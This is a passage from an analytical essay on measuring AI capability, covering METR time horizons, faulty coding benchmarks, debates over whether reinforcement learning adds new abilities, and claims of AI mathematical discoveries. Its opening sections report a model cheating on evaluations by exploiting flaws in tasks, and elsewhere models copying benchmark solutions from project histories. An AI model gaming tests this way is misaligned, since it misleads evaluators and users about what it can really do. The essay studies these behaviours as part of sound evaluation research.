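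The cheating can reasonably be treated as evidence of capability. A safety evaluator wants to know what a system could do, including in ways nobody intended. Finding an undisclosed flaw in a test environment takes some of the same skill as finding one in a company's network, yet scoring the cheating as zero gives the model the same result as one that gave up. The behaviour also occurs outside METR's tests. OpenAI replayed real coding tasks from its own employees with the new model, and Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that in about 1 in 400 the model did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to.

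A model that gets the answer to a machine-learning problem by exploiting a flaw in the task hasn't shown that it can do machine learning. Counting the run as a success also makes the human timings meaningless. If people needed eight hours to solve a task honestly but could have exploited the same flaw in 20 minutes, the model has completed a different, 20-minute task. The figure of 270 hours therefore gives no reason to think that GPT-5.6 Sol could do seven weeks of a programmer's work. It is good evidence that the model can find shortcuts, but METR's tasks provide no scale for measuring that skill.

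Counting cheating as failure suits a customer who needs a system that follows the rules, but it mixes propensity with capability. The model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if the shortcut hadn't been there. On Harding and Sharadin's account, a run in which the model tried to score well without doing the task would probably not count as an attempt, so they would have reason to leave it out, as they do with refusals. But the remaining runs aren't a random sample. If a model looks for shortcuts mainly when it is stuck, removing those runs will make it seem more capable than it is. In this case, leaving them out also removed all the data for several of the long tasks that had the most influence on the estimate.

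To investigate whether GPT-5.6 Sol could have done the work honestly, evaluators could repair the faults and run the same tasks again. They could also state the rules more explicitly, since METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat. Reporting the rate of cheating separately would give customers and regulators information that no single time horizon can provide.

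METR still assessed the model's risk. It judged that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of its rivals, and that the model wouldn't enable fully automated AI research. METR relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied. That is sensible for a model that follows the trend, but independent tests are most important for catching a model that has leapt ahead of it.

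### Passing the tests and doing acceptable work

Even when a model follows the rules, success can be defined in different ways. Most coding benchmarks run a model's code against automatic tests, which are quick, cheap and the same for every model. A person who has to maintain the code also cares about qualities such as readability and documentation.

METR (2025) compared two standards for AI-written code, whether it passes tests and whether a project could accept it, on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' developers had needed 20 minutes to four hours for each task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote code that passed the developers' tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR's researchers then read one attempt at each of 15 tasks and asked whether the project could accept it without substantial further work. None of the attempts met that standard, including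 the four that had passed the tests.

All four attempts lacked adequate tests, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix such an attempt, about a third of the time the average task had originally taken. The model had therefore saved some work without finishing the job. Four attempts is a very small sample, and METR's researchers do not decide what these projects accept. Both projects also have unusually high standards.

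A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), dealt with some of these problems. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems that programmers had already fixed in open-source projects. The model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check its solution. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 solutions from five models, without being told whether a person or a model had written them. Most of the solutions had passed the tests.

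The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human solutions, all of which their projects had previously accepted, and accepted only 68% of them. METR took this as a measure of how much such decisions vary and adjusted for it by dividing the models' acceptance rates by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate, for example, would get an adjusted score of 50%. Scores based on the maintainers' decisions were 35 percentage points lower than those based on the tests before the adjustment, and about 24 points lower after it. Even with the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests.

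Maintainers rejected some solutions for being untidy or ignoring the project's conventions, which someone could dismiss as a matter of taste, but they rejected others for breaking other code or not fixing the problem. The time horizon was also shorter when maintainers, rather than tests, judged the solutions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% horizon fell from about 50 minutes to about 8. METR trusts the direction of that difference more than the exact values, because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths.

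METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers normally revise their solutions after a reviewer comments on them. Better instructions might have fixed many of the faults in style. The models may therefore have been capable of producing acceptable code, in the safety evaluators' sense of capability. But a company that wanted to use their first attempts without review would still have had to deal with the faults. The newest of these models dates from 2025, so the gap may be different for the systems of late 2026.

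### When the test rejects the right answer

Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular way of writing the solution. One set of tests looked for a function by a name that the description never mentioned.
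- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description didn't ask for. One description covered a single bug, but its tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. That figure amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. If nobody could solve those without inside knowledge, an honest and otherwise perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to measure real improvement.

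Models could have seen the problems and their solutions beforehand, because both are public. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one case, it mentioned in its reasoning a later version of the software that had introduced the feature the tests required. OpenAI also got models from three companies, including its own, to reproduce details of some original solutions or problem descriptions from memory. Passing a faulty problem may therefore be better evidence of contamination than of programming skill.

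OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro too and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a process relying largely on AI agents found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and that human engineers found 249 (34.1%).

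These figures imply that models were passing broken tasks. If 34.1% of the tasks are broken and a model passes 80.3%, at least 14.4% of all the tasks must be both broken and passed. Weak tests account for some of this overlap, since the engineers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks was tests that could let an incomplete solution through. The rest must come from tasks with other faults, where a model had to guess or already know what the tests required. Models may also have copied solutions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' recorded histories.

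OpenAI has an interest in blaming the test when its models fail, but it also reported faults that raise scores. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, which describes a separate audit of the full set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. That range is compatible with OpenAI's higher figures, which also include tasks that are too easy to pass.

Together, the audits and METR's reviews show that a benchmark's tests can reject correct solutions and also accept unusable ones, and that these errors don't reliably cancel out. METR assumed in its 2026 study that the tests rarely reject good work, after maintainers found valid solutions among the rejected ones for only 1 of 27 problems. OpenAI's audit suggests that this assumption is too optimistic for the harder problems, but it doesn't weaken METR's main finding, which concerns solutions that passed the tests.

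### Human judges and graded results

One response is to have people judge more of the work. METR did this in its latest capability tests, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of a report by *MIT Technology Review*, says that METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. One required models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, although their results on automatically marked tasks kept improving quickly.

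Developers can train models by rewarding them for passing automatic tests, so one would expect faster progress on such tasks. But usefulness to METR's staff is also a demanding standard, and the comparison would be more informative if it showed how many human designs the same judges would accept. METR's maintainers had rejected almost a third of the human code they reviewed.

METR has also tried replacing the pass mark with a sliding scale. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI system would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI system is better value. METR tested the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where it estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The measure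 gives credit for partial progress, but someone still has to check that the progress is real. METR found that apparent gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were only random variation.

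## Whether training creates abilities or makes existing ones reliable

METR's time horizons depend on how often a model must succeed, and training can make a model succeed more often without changing which tasks it can solve. A new model that gets twice as many problems right on the first attempt may have learned to solve new ones, or it may succeed more often at problems the old model solved only occasionally. Researchers disagree about which of these happens in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a method developers use to train models that write out long chains of reasoning.

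The method works on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with a known answer or code with tests. The model writes a group of solutions to the same problem, and the program gives each a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. A common version then gives each solution a score:

score = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

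Training makes solutions with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If two of eight solutions are correct, each correct one scores about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Reinforcement learning may only be able to strengthen solutions that a language model already finds occasionally. But a model that gets better at one step of a solution might begin to solve problems it had always failed. Programs trained by reinforcement learning have also discovered new strategies in games such as Go, which led many researchers to expect the same of language models.

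### Success within k attempts

Researchers separate new abilities from greater reliability by giving the model many attempts at each problem and reporting pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If the base model (the model before this training) matches the trained model when both have enough attempts, the training has probably improved reliability more than it has widened the range of problems the model can solve.

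An evaluator could estimate pass@k by making k attempts and seeing whether any succeeds, but the result would depend heavily on luck. The usual method is to make a larger number of attempts, n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, and the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct attempt. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct, 56 of the 252 ways to choose five attempts include neither correct one, so pass@5 is about 78%. The evaluator averages this figure over all the problems. When k equals n, the estimate for a problem is 100% if any attempt succeeded and 0% otherwise, so pass@k at the largest values of k can depend on a few lucky attempts.

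Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem on any given attempt. After training, that chance rises to 60% for 80% of the problems and falls to zero for the rest.

| Attempts allowed (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 48% |
| 10 | 40% | 80% |
| 32 | 81% | 80% |
| 100 | 99% | 80% |

The two models' lines cross near k = 32 attempts. The trained model is the better choice for someone who needs a single answer, and the base model is better for someone who can run 100 attempts and check them automatically. Training made most of the problems much easier for the model to solve but left it unable to solve the rest, so which model is "more capable" depends on k.

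### Base models catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models. It compared trained models with their base models on mathematics, programming and visual problems, typically allowing 128 to 1,024 attempts. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of attempts increased. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead of its trained version after 128 attempts. A smaller base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME competition at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

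Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes existing solutions easier to find but adds no fundamentally new reasoning, and that it often narrows the range of problems a model can solve. *RL-PLUS* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) calls this narrowing "capability boundary collapse".

The more detailed results are less one-sided. Yue and colleagues trained one base model with six reinforcement-learning algorithms and gave every model 256 attempts per problem. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the trained versions solved 96.4% to 97.4% and the base model solved 96.2%. On a harder set of 821 problems, the trained versions solved 67.0% to 69.7% and the base model solved 69.1%. Training had therefore barely changed the range of solvable problems, though longer training narrowed it more clearly. When the researchers trained one version for three times as long, its first-attempt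 accuracy on the harder set rose from 25.1% to 28.3%, but the share of problems it solved within 256 attempts fell from 68.3% to 63.9%.

They also tested distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger one. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every k. This shows that pass@k can detect when training widens the range of problems a model can solve.

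### Correct answers from faulty reasoning

A base model could also catch up by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of getting any given problem right at least once. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as successful only if both the chain of thought (CoT) and the final answer are correct.

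One study compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with its trained version, using another language model to judge the reasoning. By this stricter measure, the trained model scored higher at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

Yue and colleagues had already checked for lucky guesses by reading some of the solutions. For each model, they looked at the GSM8K problems it solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model to 23 of its 25. For AIME, they first removed problems that the base model could occasionally answer without showing reasoning. Of the hardest remaining problems, the base model had sound solutions to five of six, excluding one unclear case, and the trained model to four of six. These samples are small, but they show that the base models were not just guessing.

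Base models caught up in programming too. Guessing is also an unlikely explanation for this result, because it is very hard to pass a full set of tests by luck, although weak tests can let incomplete solutions through.

Wen and colleagues' result depends on how well the judge recognises sound reasoning. If a base model produces only one sound solution in 1,024 attempts and the judge rejects it, the problem counts as unsolved. Wen and colleagues say that manual checks confirmed the judge's reliability. A larger manual check, focused on problems where only one or two solutions appear sound, would help resolve the disagreement between the two studies.

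Wen and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for why rewarding answers should improve reasoning. Let *p* be the share of a model's solutions that use sound reasoning. Let *α* be the chance that a solution with sound reasoning reaches the right answer, and *β* the same chance for a solution with faulty reasoning. In a large group of solutions, those with sound reasoning receive an average score of

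(1 − *p*)(*α* − *β*) / *σ*

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is positive whenever sound reasoning is more likely than faulty reasoning to give the right answer. If *p* is 20%, *α* is 90% and *β* is 10%, solutions with sound reasoning score about 1.5 on average and the others about −0.4. The training then favours sound reasoning even though the program checks only the answer.

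The argument explains how rare sound reasoning becomes common, and Yue and colleagues could accept that explanation. It doesn't explain how sound reasoning could first appear on a problem where the model produces none, because training would then have no sound solutions to strengthen.

### Starting from zero successes

Problems that the base model never solves are a better test of whether training can create an ability. An early claim of success came from ProRL, a 2025 project by Mingjie Liu and colleagues that continued reinforcement learning for much longer than usual. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that ProRL extended a model's reasoning on puzzles made of letters arranged in two dimensions, where the base model had done poorly. Longer training can't be enough by itself, since it narrowed the range of solvable problems in Yue and colleagues' experiment. Sun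 and colleagues add that ProRL's large mixture of training problems makes it hard to tell what caused the improvement.

They therefore built DELTA, a set of programming problems they could control more closely. One group of problems comes from *Manufactoria*, a 2010 computer game in which players sort robots that carry strips of coloured tape. The researchers replaced the game's pictures with a new programming language, so models were unlikely to have seen solutions in their training data. In one family of problems, the program has to accept every tape that contains a particular sequence of colours and reject the rest.

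A Qwen model with four billion parameters solved none of the 100 test problems in this family with 128 attempts at each. After training, it solved all of them.

Ordinary training on these problems had failed because every attempt received a reward of zero. Sun and colleagues therefore began by rewarding the model for the share of tests its program passed. This partial credit wasn't enough to teach the model to write complete solutions, but it brought the model close enough to find one occasionally. They then went back to rewarding only programs that passed every test. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

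This is the best evidence in the dispute that reinforcement learning can produce an ability the base model lacked for practical purposes. On any one problem, 128 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 2%. But across 100 problems there were 12,800 failures, so the base model's average success rate was probably below 1 in 4,000. The base model may still have had the ability at a very low rate, but nobody using it normally would have found it.

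On a harder family of *Manufactoria* problems, partial credit helped a little, but the model never wrote a complete solution. Sun and colleagues also trained the model to write simulations of bouncing balls. It succeeded in 60% to 70% of attempts at some new combinations of skills it had practised separately, but almost never succeeded on cases that needed a different kind of solution, such as balls whose paths repeat perfectly.

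Partial credit also gives a model more information than a pass or fail does. DELTA is therefore compatible with Yue and colleagues' results for ordinary training, but not with the claim that reinforcement learning can never take a model beyond what it could already do. Sun and colleagues say that reinforcement learning may sharpen old skills or produce new ones, depending on the rewards, the data and the difficulty of the problems.

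Another way to help a model with problems it never solves is to show it a few solutions. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained five models with seven or eight billion parameters in three rounds. In each round, they gave a model 256 attempts at every training problem to find those it rarely or never solved. They then fine-tuned it on a teacher model's solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems before returning to reinforcement learning.

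Average pass@256 on three mathematics tests rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The effect of ordinary reinforcement learning varied widely, from a gain of 24 points for one model on one test to a loss of 18 for another, so it doesn't always narrow the range of problems a model can solve.

Cai and colleagues count 538 cases in which a base model failed a test problem in all 256 attempts. After the new training, the models solved 226 of them. Unsolved cases fell only to 350, so the trained models must have failed in 38 cases where the base models had succeeded. These counts are approximate, since the accuracy figures for one model imply 53 unsolved problems, but the reported count is 86.

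Some of the gains may also not have come from better reasoning. One of the five base models solved none of the 2024 AIME problems on the first attempt and only 16.7% in 256 attempts, even though Wen and colleagues had considered it powerful enough to judge other models' reasoning. Something in the test conditions, such as a limit on answer length, may have held it back, and training may have taught it to cope with those conditions. Testing the base models with different prompts and allowing longer answers would show how much of the improvement remains.

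The teacher's solutions also make it hard to credit reinforcement learning alone, because Yue and colleagues had already found that learning from a stronger model can extend the range of problems a model can solve. Cai and colleagues compared their method with ordinary reinforcement learning, but not with fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions alone. Dong and colleagues' results are hard to interpret for the same reason. Their method produces higher pass@k curves than the base model's, but it mixes outside solutions into the training and also gives extra weight to correct steps to which the model assigns low probability. Both studies are evidence that training can add abilities when it includes new information, but not that a model can discover them from its own attempts.

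### Agents that look things up

Mathematics problems usually give a model everything it needs at the start, whereas an agent can gather information as it works. To account for this, *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) introduces PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when the agent can interact with its tools up to T times in each attempt. An agent asked for the nationality of a film's director may have to search for the director's name and then search for that person. If it can search only once per attempt, more attempts won't give it the second search.

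Zhai and colleagues trained an agent by reinforcement learning on 200 questions that required searches, and trained another copy of the same model to imitate expert solutions to those questions. The final test included 100 questions that needed two linked searches, with 64 attempts at each question and up to five rounds of interaction per attempt.

| Agent | Questions solved at least once |
|---|---|
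| Base model | 77 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 81 |
| Trained to imitate experts | 73 |

On a single attempt, the base model scored 36.3%, slightly higher than the 33.5% scored by the agent trained with reinforcement learning. The trained agent overtook it at around four attempts, and its lead grew with more attempts. Yue and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Zhai and colleagues conclude that the training expanded what the agent could do.

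The difference from the base model is small, however. The trained agent solved five questions that the base model hadn't, and failed one that the base model had solved. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur by chance about 22% of the time. Some questions could also switch between solved and unsolved without any change in ability. A question with a 1% success rate both before and after training has about a 25% chance of appearing newly solved and the same chance of appearing newly failed. Repeating the test with several hundred attempts at each of these six questions would show whether their success rates had changed.

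The evidence that reinforcement learning worked better than imitation is stronger. Of the ten questions that only one of the two agents solved, the agent trained with reinforcement learning solved nine. A split that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

Zhai and colleagues attribute the improvement to "reweighting", in which training shifts the agent towards strategies the base model already used that more often lead to a correct answer. Yue and colleagues describe much the same process but deny that it creates new abilities. The two groups therefore disagree partly about what has to change before an ability counts as new.

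### Anything solvable with unlimited attempts

Zhai and colleagues define an agent's capability boundary, for a given number of interactions, as the set of problems it can solve at least once "under unlimited re-sampling". Training expands the boundary if the trained agent can solve a problem that the base model couldn't solve with any number of attempts. The definition is attractive because it separates what an agent can do from how reliably it does it.

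For a language model with ordinary, untruncated sampling, the boundary contains every problem with a solution that fits within the length limit. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary some probability. The probability of a whole text is the product of these numbers, so it is also greater than zero, and every correct solution within the limit would eventually appear. The same is true of Harding and Sharadin's program that picks words at random. Training could therefore neither expand nor shrink the boundary, and the claim that reinforcement learning creates no new abilities would be true whatever the experiments found.

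A model's probability of producing a correct solution can be extremely small. If a solution needs 100 particular tokens and the model gives each a 1% chance, the whole solution has a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random text would contain a correct solution given an astronomically large number of attempts. They base their conclusions on practical numbers of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024.

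Many experiments use truncated sampling, which does rule some texts out. Yue and colleagues used a common form, top-p sampling, with p set to 0.95. At each step it keeps only the most likely tokens, adding them from most to least likely until their probabilities total at least 95%. Suppose three possible next tokens have probabilities of 60%, 36% and 4%. The first two total 96%, so the model never chooses the third. If every correct solution needs that third token, the problem is outside the boundary, however many attempts the model makes.

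This makes the boundary depend on the sampling rule. If training changes the three probabilities to 60%, 34% and 6%, the first two total only 94%, and the third becomes available. The model would seem to have gained an ability, although the third probability rose by only two points. An evaluator could produce the same "new" ability in the base model by turning truncation off.

A definition with a finite budget of attempts is more useful. An evaluator could say that a model can solve a problem if it has at least a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts, which requires a success rate of about 1.2% per attempt. Under this definition, training can make a problem solvable or unsolvable, and experiments can detect the change. The budget should be a number of attempts that the model's users could make and check.

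However, any budget creates an arbitrary cut-off. With 256 attempts, a rise in the success rate from 1% to 2% would count as a new ability, while a rise from 5% to 60% would count only as greater reliability. Reporting the success rate for each problem before and after training avoids this, because readers can then apply their own budget.

Checking the reasoning excludes lucky guesses, but it doesn't fix a definition of capability that allows unlimited attempts, because any sound chain of reasoning also has some probability of appearing. Harding and Sharadin require that a model succeed reliably when it tries, which would exclude both the lucky guess and the proof that appears once in 10²⁰⁰ attempts. An evaluator who wants to use pass@k for claims about reasoning therefore needs to limit the number of attempts and check the solutions.

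By that standard, if the solutions are sound and the user can make 100 attempts, a rise in success rate from 5% to 60% is an improvement in reliability. The *Manufactoria* result is different, because the base model would probably have needed thousands of attempts for each success. For almost any practical purpose, it is reasonable to call the trained model's success a new ability, even though the base model already gave the correct programs a tiny probability.

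## What counts as a new research idea or discovery

A model that learns to solve puzzles it used to fail has gained an ability, but its solutions may already be known to others. A company that announces an AI discovery is claiming more than a new ability, and the word "discovery" covers four questions that can have different answers.

| Question | Evidence that helps to answer it | How the evidence can mislead |
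|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | A checked proof or a repeated experiment | The proof may be of a slightly different statement |
| Is it absent from the literature? | A search by specialists | An obscure paper may already contain it |
| Did the system reach it without being given the answer? | The prompts, the training data and a full record of the work | A user, a researcher or a document may have supplied the key step |
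| Does it matter to the field? | Specialists' opinions and later use | Early opinions may be wrong, and later use takes years |

Under Boden's distinction, a result can be new to a model but not to history. If a model repeated a proof from a user's private draft, the proof could be correct, valuable and absent from the literature, but the user, not the model, would have discovered it.

### Research ideas

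A research idea is only a proposal, so reviewers have to guess whether it would work. *Tree-of-Ideas* (2026) has reviewers score ideas out of ten for novelty, significance, feasibility, expected effectiveness and groundedness, which means how well the idea's claims rest on named papers or results. The novelty score depends partly on whether the proposal refers adequately to related work, so a new idea with poor references could lose marks for novelty.

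Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, made the first direct comparison between a language model's research ideas and those of experts. They recruited more than 100 natural language processing researchers to write ideas and to review ideas without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The reviewers judged the model's ideas more novel and slightly less feasible. The difference in novelty was statistically significant at the 5% level, so it was probably not due to chance, but significance doesn't measure the size of the difference.

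Reviewers can compare an idea only with work they know. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 88,184 papers relevant to machine-learning systems alone, so a reviewer who had read 2,000 of them would know about 2%. Gupta and Pruthi (2025) looked for overlap with existing papers and found that AI-generated research proposals sometimes borrowed from earlier work without acknowledging it. Reviewers could still rate such proposals as highly novel, because they may not know the earlier work.

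The 2024 study had also proposed having researchers carry out the ideas, to see whether the early ratings predicted better research. A 2025 follow-up did this and had reviewers rate the results. According to Zhong and colleagues, the advantage of the model's ideas narrowed once researchers carried them out. Carrying out an idea can expose a method that doesn't work or a plan that was too vague, though it can't change whether an earlier paper contains the idea. A high rating for a proposal is therefore weak evidence that the finished project will be good.

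Zhong and colleagues instead judged ideas against what human researchers went on to do. They had six language models write more than 90,000 proposals based on the literature of four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025. They then compared the proposals with papers that people in those areas published between January and August 2026.

To compare ideas, a language model first summarises every paper and proposal under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. For each human paper, a judge model examines the five most similar proposals and records the headings on which at least one of them agrees with the paper. Agreement on something unusual counts for more:

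weight of a heading = −log₂(share of human papers that match another human paper on it)

If half of the papers match another paper on type of contribution and only 1 in 32 match on research plan, type of contribution has a weight of 1 and research plan has a weight of 5.

The models' proposals reached about 18% of the human level for ideas and 26% for the literature they cited. The human level is how much the 2026 papers matched one another, which is low because researchers seldom do the same thing. The papers matched on only 10.5% to 13.9% of the weighted content, depending on the area, so the proposals covered only about 2% of that content. The proposals matched human papers more often on problems and motivations than on approaches and plans.

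A good idea that nobody else had would score zero on this measure, although that is what many people mean by a discovery. Zhong and colleagues therefore asked experts to review proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. Proposals that matched no human paper did worst, which suggests that most were weak ideas rather than opportunities people had missed. But the experts were still predicting success, and the 2025 follow-up gives some reason to distrust such predictions.

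The comparison also favours people in two ways. A researcher writing in August 2026 could build on papers from earlier that year, which the models could not see. The human papers also include only ideas that somebody thought worth finishing, whereas the proposals include everything the models submitted. The gap in judgement is probably smaller than the difference in scores, but I can't say by how much.

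Contamination doesn't seem to have raised the scores, because models trained before 2026 matched more of the human ideas than later models that might have seen the papers. In machine-learning systems, for instance, when agents could read one another's earlier proposals, Llama 4 Scout (April 2025) covered 5.95% of the weighted content and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (July 2026) covered 2.32%.

### Solved problems that looked open

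Even in mathematics, where a proof is either valid or not, a claim that a result is new can be wrong. In October 2025, OpenAI's then vice president of science, Kevin Weil, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). These are questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogues them on a website. GPT-5 had in fact found solutions that people had already published.

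Finding a forgotten solution is useful because it saves mathematicians from working on a problem already solved. It shows skill in searching the literature, which is different from skill in proving theorems. The mistake was possible because "open" on a list of problems means only that the list's compiler knows of no solution.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten more results, this time with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step. Because of this check, readers don't have to trust the model's reasoning. SiliconANGLE points out that a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters.

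That confirmation can change the count substantially. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which an AI agent attempted 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. The nine statements came from only seven problems, because some problems had several parts or variants. Adamczewski and Bloom consider four of the seven unambiguously resolved. In one of the others, the meaning of "density" was unclear. The agent disproved the statement under one reading and proved it under another, and the statement remains open under a third.

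We can learn little about a model's ability from even a correct count of its successes unless we also know how many times it failed. Ten solutions from twelve attempts would be far more impressive than ten from a thousand. eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged unsuccessful attempts at other major problems, but that the company did not disclose how many. The mathematician Terence Tao has made the same complaint about AI mathematics in general. He adds that companies often leave out the cost and the amount of human guidance, and that it is hard to tell how much of a solution was already in the literature.

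### How a budget changes the count

Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, released a benchmark in September 2026 that deals with most of these complaints. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open on his website. He looked for ones whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had produced it. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean without human help or internet access, though it has an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier.

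The official test allows one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68. It disproved problem 74, about colouring infinite networks, for $218, and proved problem 126, about the prime factors of sums, for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 resolved none.

Astra also disproved a third conjecture, problem 1, during the same run, but Adamczewski and Bloom excluded it after recalculating the costs and finding that it had cost $405. Attempts were meant to stop at $300, but OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the testing software used the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra turned out to cost about twice as much, and attempts that appeared to stop at $300 had really cost $545 to $572.

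They made further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across everything they tried, Astra resolved five conjectures at least once.

| What counts as solved | Conjectures solved | Share of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| One official attempt, at most $300 at Astra's real prices | 2 | 3% |
| One official attempt, including the accidental extra budget | 3 | 4% |
| Any attempt, with larger budgets and varied set-ups | 5 | 7% |

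A stricter budget of $200 would also have changed the result, because neither of the two official solutions would have counted and Astra would have tied with the other models at zero. Yet Astra solved both of those problems reliably. It solved problem 74 in all six attempts, for between $47 and $271, and problem 126 in all four. It solved the two conjectures that appeared only in the extra attempts, problems 548 and 571, in one of three tries each, for $363 and $617 respectively.

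The count of five resembles pass@k because it credits Astra with any conjecture it solved at least once, but Astra did not try every conjecture the same number of times. It completed two to five attempts at 56 of the 63 conjectures it never solved, and all 172 of those attempts failed. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) stresses that the extra attempts are not a benchmark score. They still help show what Astra can do with more money, while results from the fixed budget are better for comparing it with other models.

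The correction for price is imperfect because Astra's budget display showed about $160 when the model had spent $300. Astra may therefore have planned for a longer attempt than the rules allowed. With an accurate display, it might have settled on a promising approach sooner.

Epoch AI puts the cost of the official run at roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution. It puts the cost of all attempts at more than $220,000, or at least $44,000 per solution. The $20,000 matches 68 attempts at $300 each. I calculate from the paper's prices that the run would have cost about $37,000 with the accidental extra budget, so the cost of a discovery also depends on which budget is counted.

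### Whether the mathematics is new and important

No solution to any of the 68 conjectures was known in August 2026, so Astra could not have copied a complete proof. That rules out a repeat of what happened with GPT-5, but a proof of an open problem may still contain few new ideas. Adamczewski and Bloom describe contamination as a spectrum, from reproducing a published proof to recombining known techniques in ways that amount to real research. They say that even a famous problem might be solved by a small change to an existing method, and that experts may need some time to recognise this.

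Counting Astra's ideas is difficult for the same reason. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom thought that its six disproofs of problem 74 used three distinct arguments, and that its four proofs of problem 126 also used three. They considered the two disproofs of problem 1 essentially the same.

Problem 1 is also the best example of a result that matters more than its effect on the score. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different total. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest member of such a set of *n* numbers must be at least some fixed positive fraction of 2ⁿ. Before Astra, the best construction reached a fraction of about 0.22. Astra showed that for any positive fraction, some large enough set gets below it, so the conjecture is false.

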